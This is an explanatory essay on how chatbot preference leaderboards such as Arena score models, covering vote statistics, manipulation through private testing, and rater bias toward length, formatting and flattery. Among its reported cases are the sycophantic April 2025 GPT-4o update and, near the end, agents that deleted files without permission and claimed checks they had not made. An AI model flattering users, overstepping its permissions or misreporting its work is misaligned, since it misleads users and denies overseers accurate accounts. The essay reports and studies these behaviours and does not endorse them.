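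With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, so even if Arena spread the votes evenly, each pair would have only about 100. Many pairs have never met, because Arena retired one model before the other arrived. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single score and predicts every win rate from the gap between two scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

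Software finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Adding 100 points to every score would not change any of the predictions, so a score of 1,527 has no meaning by itself.

| Score gap | Predicted win rate of the higher model | Decisive head-to-head votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 510 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 134 |
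| 200 | 76.0% | 39 |

The last column uses the sample-size formula from earlier. Ranks can make these gaps look larger than they are. In mid-November the model in 100th place had 1,439 points, 87 fewer than Carbon, so voters would still prefer its answer to Carbon's nearly four times in ten.

The main board's scores also include ties, which Arena counts as half a win for each side. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that this pulls scores together. A second version of the board leaves out ties and keeps about three-quarters of the votes. Carbon led Claude Opus 4.7 by 31 points on that version, compared with 25 on the main board. The board without ties is the right one for predicting a model's win rate among votes that pick a winner.

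### How votes against third models help

If model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model C, and model B wins 57 of 100 against C, then A is about 100 points above C and B is about 50 points above C. A should therefore beat B about 57% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

Now suppose A and B are also compared directly and split 100 votes evenly. These votes suggest no gap, while the votes against C suggest that A leads by 50 points. The Bradley–Terry model weights each estimate by its precision and puts A about 16 points ahead. The direct estimate gets about twice as much weight because the indirect one combines the random errors of two comparisons.

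Comparing two models through their results against other opponents takes more votes than comparing them head to head. Distinguishing two models 20 points apart takes about 3,200 decisive head-to-head votes. If each model instead faces other, evenly matched opponents whose scores are already well known, it takes about 6,400 decisive votes per model, or four times as many in total. But those votes also help compare both models with the other models on the leaderboard.

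Comparing two models through a shared opponent works only to the extent that one number can describe each model. If A does well against C because it writes better code, and B meets C mostly on poetry, comparing A with B through their results against C can mislead. Chiang and colleagues calculate confidence intervals that remain valid when the formula isn't exactly right, but the score then only summarizes win rates that may vary from opponent to opponent.

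### Intervals and shared ranks

Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate is worth about seven score points. The quick rule for a win rate's margin of error, 1/√n, therefore becomes about 700/√n score points, where n is the number of votes on a model. For Carbon's 4,273 votes that gives about 11 points, close to the 10 that Arena reported in mid-November:

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
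|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |

A model's rank spread is the range of places it could hold, given the intervals. Its best possible place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Chiang and colleagues used this as the model's official rank, so several models could share a rank. By that rule, the top three models in the table would all rank first.

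Two models' scores can differ by more than the margin of error even when their intervals overlap. Argon's interval runs from 1517 to 1527 and Muse Wonder's from 1505 to 1517, so they touch. But the gap between the scores is 11 points with a margin of error of about 8, which excludes zero. The gap's margin is smaller than the sum of the two separate margins because both scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. Still, a cautious rule makes sense for readers who compare many pairs in a long table.

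Arena also publishes boards for particular kinds of prompts, and these have fewer votes. On one, the leader scored 1564 ± 25 from only 605 votes. On another, the leader had a rank spread of 1 to 13. A new model with few votes can easily reach the top of a small board by luck. Scores at the top can be close even in the largest categories. The software and IT board of Arena (2026) had 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total, and its top two models were one point apart, a gap that would take over a million head-to-head votes to confirm.

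### Careless votes and rigged votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) tested what happens when some visitors vote at random. They replaced 10% of about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models with random votes and recalculated the ranking. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th place to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed in 21st.

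These moves are less serious than they sound. Replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones shrinks the gaps between models by about a tenth and tends to leave their order unchanged. The jumps were probably due to chance in a small dataset. The 64 models had about 1,800 votes each on average, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so places in the middle of the table were already uncertain. Models five places apart can also have nearly equal scores. On the mid-November board, the models in places 36 to 41 all had 1,474 or 1,475 points. If 10% of nine million votes were random, the best models' leads would look slightly smaller, but the order would change little.

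Nobody knows how many Arena votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues argue that disagreement between voters can't reveal the number. They asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions with no time limit. The highest of the 20 agreement scores was 0.27, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues think it may be easier to find careless voters than careless votes, by checking whether each person's votes produce a ranking of the models similar to everyone else's.

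Chiang and colleagues described a test for Arena that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In September 2025, the site began to remove votes from people whose voting patterns were statistically anomalous, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Rigged votes are more dangerous than careless ones because they all favor the same model. Huang and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million were enough to change the top rankings. The large number of total votes offers little protection, because a model's score depends mainly on votes in its own matchups, and a new leader may have only a few thousand. Proposed defenses include requiring people to log in, limiting how often they can vote and detecting suspicious patterns. Arena already used bot detection and daily voting limits in 2024, but Zhao and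 colleagues showed that the bot detection could be bypassed.

### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its leader. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most and then recalculates all the scores. In an old set of 57,477 Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 took first place from another after just two votes were removed.

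The second-placed model lost both votes, one to the model ranked 43rd and the other to the model ranked 45th. Such upsets have a large effect in the Bradley–Terry model because it adjusts scores by how surprising each result is. If a model is expected to beat an opponent 95% of the time, a loss moves its score about 19 times as much as a win.

Other rankings were fragile too. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the leader of Arena's board for questions about images, and removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a basketball ranking. MT-Bench, which uses fixed questions and expert raters, was much sturdier. Its leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and raters may explain this, but MT-Bench had only six models, and a larger gap between the top models would have the same effect.

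The basketball result suggests that the main cause is close competition rather than bad voting. The method also searches for the most damaging votes, which accidental errors would not single out. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that random changes barely affected the order of the models. They also tried to raise the lower of two neighboring models until its whole interval lay above the other's. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of their scores, but in several datasets it still took less than 5% of the votes.

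If the two versions of GPT-4 switch ranks, it doesn't matter to a reader who treats them as tied. The result is a problem mainly for headlines about which model is first.

### Private tests of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known criticism of Arena. The researchers examined data on about two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that some companies tested many versions of a model under hidden names and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the board.

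This is the selective reporting described in the previous section, on a larger scale. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model and each gets 3,000 votes. Each score has a typical random error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring copy will on average score about 13 points too high.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent. They gave about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, a number the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the calculation above.

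An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 51.6%, but it can make a large difference in rank. In mid-November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 1,507 points, and the model in 11th place had 1,496.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

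Arena's better argument is that luck affects a score less as new votes arrive. If a version enters the board with a score that is 11 points too high by luck after 3,000 votes, the excess falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 30,000. In September 2025 Arena began labeling the scores of anonymously tested models "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the release.

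Testing many versions of a model gives a company a second advantage, which new votes don't remove. The versions really do differ, so a company that tests 27 can find one that Arena's voters especially like. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, although chance could explain much of that gap. Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps companies find the versions people prefer. It says any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, under rules it has published since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by university labs and concluded that only some companies knew about the option.

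"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's stated policy is to publish results only for publicly available models, so readers can't see how many attempts preceded a score.

### Unequal numbers of votes

Arena doesn't show all models equally often. According to Singh and colleagues, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons in early 2025, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies tend to have several of those models.

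Ten times as many votes make a model's confidence interval about a third as wide, but they don't raise its score. Appearing more often could still give a company's model an unfair advantage, because the company collects more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write and can train on them. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. When the share went from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This suggests that the data are valuable, but Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain among human voters.

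One dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, separately at 29.7%. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in matchups, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts and old opponents, so comparing it with a new model depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

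### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. People who tried it were puzzled because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. The likely explanation, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version from the one it released to the public, "optimized for conversationality". Arena said it had helped Meta with testing before the release, as it had many other companies.

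The released version of Maverick has since collected enough votes for a precise score. On November 22, 2026, it ranked 260th. Most of the models above it are newer, but they include GPT-4o from May 2024, which was almost a year old when Maverick came out.

More votes could not have prevented this mistake, which was to apply one model's score to another with almost the same name. Second place may have accurately reflected voters' preferences for the version they saw. Anyone choosing a chatbot from a leaderboard should therefore check that the exact version and settings listed are the ones on offer. The current board makes this easier by showing settings such as "High" and "Max" beside many names.

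### Who votes, and on which prompts

Arena's voters are whoever visits the site. In January 2024, 77% of their conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. The large share of votes on software and IT prompts suggests that programmers and other technical users are still overrepresented. Arena can publish separate leaderboards for different kinds of prompts, but its voters still wouldn't be representative of the public.

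Prolific's Humaine leaderboard, by contrast, presents the results of Petrova and colleagues, who recruited people by demographic group and then weighted the groups to match census figures.

Weighting votes to match the population can change which model wins. Suppose people under 35 prefer model A in 60% of comparisons and older people prefer it in 45%. If 80% of a site's voters are under 35, A wins 57% of the votes. In a population where only 30% are under 35, A would win 49.5%. A million more votes from the same site would only make the 57% more precise. In Petrova and colleagues' study, Magistral Medium's ranks among younger and older people differed enough to suggest that real age differences can matter.

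Humaine covers only the United States and Britain, and its participants are paid to chat, while Arena's visitors often have a real task. Humaine also has far fewer votes, so it is less able to distinguish between closely ranked chatbots. It is the more useful guide when choosing a chatbot for the general public in either country, while Arena's software board is more useful when choosing one for programmers.

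The mix of prompts on Arena also changes over time. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models, and in May it started counting those votes. Those votes come from longer conversations, with more difficult prompts and more coding. Voters were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with.

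Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. In effect, the software estimates how many points a model gains from being on the left and includes them when it predicts a vote, so the left-hand model gets no credit for its position. The site uses the same technique to adjust for the length and formatting of answers. Such a correction can remove only a bias that someone has noticed and recorded, so the site can't adjust for voters' ages if it doesn't know them.

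### A leaderboard paid by the companies it ranks

Arena began as a university project and is now a business. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. The money comes from detailed performance analyses, which Arena began selling to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use, so the income isn't guaranteed to continue.

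Arena therefore ranks the models of some companies that pay it. It has a reason to please them, but also to protect its reputation, since it would have little to sell if nobody trusted its leaderboard. In its 2025 reply to Singh and colleagues, before it sold this service, Arena described its mission as "truthful and scientific evaluation" and said its testing rules were the same for everyone. None of the criticisms discussed here shows that a payment changed a score. But because Arena doesn't publish the results of private tests, outsiders can't fully check how it treats its customers.

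Arena has also started using measures other than votes. In June 2026 it opened Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks such as writing and running programs. The ranking uses signs of success or failure, such as whether people download the finished files or have to correct the model. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures problems such as unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is complete.

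These measures depend more on Arena's own decisions than a count of votes does. For example, its score for how well models respond to correction originally gave models no credit for avoiding mistakes. Arena changed the definition in September 2026. Two weeks later it changed how it scores errors in running commands, partly by having an AI model judge which failures were real, and many models' scores shifted. Arena announced and explained both changes. That openness matters more as the business grows, because a new definition can move a paying customer up or down the ranking without any new votes.

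## Is the preferred chatbot the better one?

The preferred chatbot is often the better one, but a blind vote can't establish that. Votes record which answer people liked, and people tend to like answers that are longer, neatly formatted, warm and in agreement with them. They also can't mark an answer down for an error they don't notice. These tendencies push many raters in the same direction, as seeing the chatbots' names would, so collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias.

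### Length, formatting and tone

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed 29,347 ratings from late 2023, when 1,396 people scored several models' answers to the same prompts on a scale of 1 to 100. Beforehand, these people had rated the importance of various qualities. They gave factual, informative answers an average importance of 89 out of 100, but were not asked about length. Of the twelve features the researchers measured, length had the strongest link to the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, even after adjustment for which model had written it.

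Raters also perceived longer answers as more factual, but perceived factuality had almost no link to the density of numbers and names, a rough sign of factual content. The 2023 models wrote briefly, with a median of 57 words per answer, so a longer answer may often have contained something useful. That would be a weaker reason to prefer a 900-word answer to a 600-word one.

Votes are also linked to formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena, and finds that bold type had the strongest link to winning of any formatting feature. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. That is about 30 points on Arena's scale, the gap between first and 11th place in mid-November 2026.

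For a 2025 analysis, Arena had an AI model label the tone of answers on its site. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

The way an answer appears on the screen can change how people rate it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares answers that appeared gradually with stored answers that appeared all at once. Among answers that people rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the thumbs-up share was about 41 percentage points lower for the stored ones.

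### How a style correction works

A leaderboard can try to separate style from content by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as Arena does for an answer's position on the screen. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, explains the method. The corrected formula replaces the gap between two models' scores with an adjusted gap:

adjusted gap = A's score − B's score + c × d

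Here d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, then divided by the standard deviation of that ratio across all votes. A difference of 20 tokens therefore has a large effect on d when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, but almost none when they are 500 and 520. Headings, lists and bold type each have a similar term. The software estimates these terms together with the models' scores.

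In the August 2024 data, c was about 43 points on Arena's scale, so an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time if the two models had equal scores and similar formatting. The terms for headings, lists and bold type were worth only 3 to 5 points each. They were larger when the group left length out of the formula, because formatted answers also tend to be long. The French figure for bold type doesn't adjust for length either, so part of those 30 points may be due to length.

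Suppose model A wins 56% of its votes against model B, a lead of about 42 points, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. If A wins only half of the votes when both answers are equally long, its advantage seems to come from length. The length term then accounts for the whole lead, and the two models get nearly equal scores. The software can estimate this term because lengths vary from prompt to prompt.

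The correction changed some models' ranks substantially in 2024. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On the French site, scores with and without the formatting correction correlated at 0.985, so the overall order barely changed, although a few models moved noticeably.

### Clear formatting can be part of a good answer

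A style correction can penalize useful formatting, as can removing the formatting before a vote. If a model writes boiler instructions for tenants as a numbered list, the correction takes away the points the model gained from the list, even though the list helps the tenants.

Length raises the same difficulty. LMSYS notes that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. The formula doesn't separate this explanation from padding, so it attributes some of the benefit of the reasoning to length. It also uses one average effect of length for all prompts, although a long answer may be welcome in a tutorial and annoying in a text message. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects for web search answers, and it returned to the uncorrected formula for its search leaderboard while it studied those effects.

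The uncorrected score predicts which model's answers people will choose as the models write them, while the corrected score estimates which they would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting. A model that ranks high only without the correction may be padding its answers, or it may be good at laying them out.

An experiment can separate these explanations better than a formula can. A tester could have an editor pad one model's answers without adding information, then ask raters to choose between the original and padded versions. Any preference for the padded version would be an effect of length alone. To test formatting, the tester could collect votes on formatted and plain versions and also measure how quickly readers find a particular fact in each.

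### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

A confident tone can mislead raters most when they can't check the facts. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they actually were.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tests how different ways of presenting AI advice affect people's judgments of 40 claims. People liked the "Alternative Framing" presentation best, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy. "Oracle" improved accuracy the most but ranked in the middle on preference, so a vote for the favorite would not have selected it.

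*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in a sample of 50 answers from rated conversations. Only 12 made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title under a real author's name. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing a chatbot until it made something up. The sample is too small to estimate how often people prefer the less accurate answer, but it shows why raters' knowledge matters.

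### Agreement with the rater

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated a sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable one, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

People also choose the flattering chatbot after trying the alternatives. In an experiment for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the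 most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared approval with accuracy using four versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, made by changing its standing instructions. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to agree with users even at the expense of the facts, and one to be mildly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. At the end, 82% of the accuracy-first version's answers were still right, compared with 60% for the default version and 9% for the most agreeable one.

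The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, each with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and the default version 4.4. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy.

This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answers and the accuracy test used different material. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to its bluntness. The most agreeable version scored no higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time in one test.

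To measure a practical result, Naveed and Fain had another 198 people revise two emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and an AI grader scored the final drafts. The drafts scored about the same whichever version people had used, although a tester who had looked only at satisfaction in the discussions would have expected the accuracy-first version to do worse. The emails were fairly easy, which may have hidden a difference.

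### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. On the night of April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

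In the training behind the update, the model wrote answers to prompts, a set of reward signals rated them, and the training process made highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift.

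Besides adding the new signal, the update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI said that each change might have contributed to the sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

User preferences also did not reveal the problem before the release. OpenAI gave the updated model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

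A side-by-side test with ten times as many users would probably have favored the update even more clearly, because training had pushed the model toward answers that users approve of and the test measured approval. OpenAI needed a different kind of test to discover the model's sycophancy, such as one that counts how often a model endorses a bad plan because the user likes it. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behavior problems even when users like the model.

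### Four tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI soon brought it back (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). Several people then tested whether GPT-4o was actually better.

An anonymous developer built a website where anyone could compare unlabeled answers from the two models, and VentureBeat reported on the early results. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, paid for its own study with 490 evaluators. Two technology sites each had one journalist compare the models, in TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 5 prompts* (2025) and Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 vs GPT-4*.

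| Test | Prompts | Raters | Names hidden? | Models and settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting site | 5, 10 or 20 per visitor, from creative writing to technical problems | Anyone who visited | Yes | GPT-4o and GPT-5 without reasoning; short, unformatted answers | Slight majority for GPT-5 among people who posted their results |
| Surge AI | 850 conversations on topics such as life advice and venting | 490 paid evaluators, who wrote the prompts | Yes | Chat versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5; normal formatting | GPT-4o 48%, GPT-5 43%, ties 9% |
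| TechRadar | 5, including a film summary and a message of condolence | One editor | No | GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o won 4, with 1 tie |
| Tom's Guide | 7, including a film summary and comfort after a job loss | One journalist | No | GPT-5 and a model named only as "GPT-4" | GPT-5 won all 7 |

Surge described its result both as a slight preference for GPT-4o and as "a clear preference". The first description is more accurate. About 408 votes went to GPT-4o and 366 to GPT-5, so GPT-4o won 52.7% of the decisive votes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 56% and a p-value of about 0.13. Reliably detecting a preference that small would take about 3,500 decisive votes. The evaluators averaged fewer than two conversations each, so repeated votes from the same person are not much of a concern. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that human evaluation reveals things other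 tests miss, but its report gives enough detail to show how close the result was.

The voting site's result is even less certain. VentureBeat gave no vote count, and the people who posted their scores may differ from those who didn't. A "slight majority" of people also doesn't measure how often each model won. A visitor with no preference who did 20 rounds would have a 41% chance of picking GPT-5 in most of them and the same chance of picking GPT-4o in most of them.

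Chance could therefore explain why voters on the site leaned toward GPT-5 and Surge's evaluators toward GPT-4o. But both results could also be right, because the tests used different topics and showed the answers differently. Surge chose personal topics where warmth matters and left out science and advanced reasoning. Its evaluators saw GPT-4o's emojis and casual phrasing in full. The voting site included technical problems, and its instructions removed the formatting and much of the length that can win votes. People could prefer GPT-4o for venting about a bad day and GPT-5 for short answers on a mixture of subjects.

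Surge's evaluators reported some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. They didn't always prefer the warmer answer. In one conversation about a lack of success in dating, GPT-4o mostly reassured the user, while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback, and the evaluator preferred GPT-5. Another evaluator wrote that talking to GPT-4o felt like talking to a friend.

The press tests disagree far more sharply. TechRadar announced "a clear winner" in its headline after a 4–0 score, but two equally good models would produce that score, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. Tom's Guide wrote in its headline that one model "dominated" after it won 7–0. A judge with no preference would be unlikely to produce that score, but this judge knew which model was which.

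Chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement between these two articles. GPT-5 won all seven decisive verdicts in one and none of the four in the other. If the eleven verdicts were randomly divided into groups of seven and four, the chance of this split would be 1 in 330.

Different prompts don't fully explain the disagreement either. Both judges asked for a film summary and for emotional support, and they chose opposite winners each time. TechRadar's editor praised GPT-4o for its bold text, extra detail and emojis, and thought GPT-5 sounded formal when writing about a death. The Tom's Guide journalist thought GPT-5 comforted people like a real friend and liked its shorter to-do list. The two judges seem to have had different tastes, and seeing the chatbots' names may have reinforced those tastes.

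The journalists, the voting site and Surge may not have tested the same models. "GPT-4" could mean GPT-4o or the much weaker original GPT-4 from 2023. ChatGPT also automatically routed requests to different versions of GPT-5, so the journalists may have tested a reasoning version on some prompts and a faster one on others. The voting site and Surge avoided this uncertainty by using GPT-5's chat version directly.

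None of the four tests systematically checked whether the answers were correct. Surge asked its evaluators to note problems with truthfulness, but on topics such as loneliness there was often little to check. Together, the tests are reasonable evidence that people disagreed about the two models' personalities, but they can't show which model gave better medical information or wrote more reliable code.

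### Professionals judging real work

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals compare AI models' work with work by human experts across 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on real work such as legal briefs and spreadsheets. Epoch AI explains that a specialist in the field then sees the task and ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a person.

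According to Snorkel AI, the best model in the first round matched or beat the human expert on about 48% of tasks. Snorkel sells AI data and has made a harder, more interactive successor to the test, called GDPval+. The 48% includes ties, so it isn't a win rate in the sense used so far. If 10% of the comparisons were ties, the model would have won 38% and lost 52%, which is a win rate of about 42% with ties excluded. The models in that round are also more than a year old.

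GDPval's results varied widely with file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. Attractive slides may have impressed the experts, but the plain-text tasks were different and may have been harder for the model. To separate these explanations, someone would have to show experts the same work in plain and polished layouts.

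Clinicians' votes test more directly whether experts prefer the safer answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 blind comparisons by at least 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to 2. A score of −1 or −2 meant a clinically important failure. The clinicians' favorite model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in the votes. The models faced somewhat different cases, which may explain part of this gap.

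The researchers' data on individual votes are more reassuring than their description of preference as a poor proxy for safety. In a subset of 5,168 comparisons, clinicians chose an answer they had scored as less accurate only 2.1% of the time. They gave both answers the same accuracy score in about 37% of comparisons. When the scores differed, they preferred the answer they had scored as more accurate about 97% of the time. When harmlessness scores differed, they preferred the higher-scoring answer about 93% of the time. Clinicians may have scored an answer generously because they already liked it, which would inflate the 97% and 93% figures.

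Elhassan and colleagues also found that "surface" features explained the votes slightly better than safety scores did. But these features included the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. Completeness can also affect safety, since an incomplete list of warning signs can endanger a patient.

The main problem is that a vote records only which of two answers the voter preferred, so a model gets the same credit for the less dangerous of two dangerous answers as for a safe one. A model can therefore deserve to win most of its comparisons and still be unfit for use.

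### When to check facts or finished tasks instead

Preference votes suit tasks where the user's own reaction is most of what matters, such as writing a bedtime story or setting the tone of a condolence letter. They add nothing when someone can check the answer, as an accountant can check a tax calculation.

Another reason to check answers directly is that rare but serious errors barely affect a win rate. Suppose chatbot A puts a wrong legal deadline in 5% of letters and chatbot B in 1%, but they are otherwise equally good. Even if raters notice every wrong deadline and always vote against it, B's win rate will be only about 52%. Detecting that preference with 90% power takes about 6,570 decisive votes. If a housing officer checks the deadlines instead, about 380 letters from each chatbot are enough to detect the difference in error rates.

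When a task takes many steps, the chatbot's final message may not show what went wrong. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions of carrying out tasks for users, and found failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming checks they had not made. A user who reads only a polished summary could easily vote for a model that did either. A tester can find these failures by reading the record of the model's actions, running the finished program or looking for the missing files.

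The housing office could first check every draft for wrong rents, wrong deadlines and promises the office can't keep, and reject any chatbot that makes too many of these errors. Tenants could then vote on the remaining chatbots' letters for clarity and tone. After choosing a chatbot, the office could count how many tenants write back because they didn't understand its reply, since tenants comparing two drafts can only guess whether the recipients will understand them.
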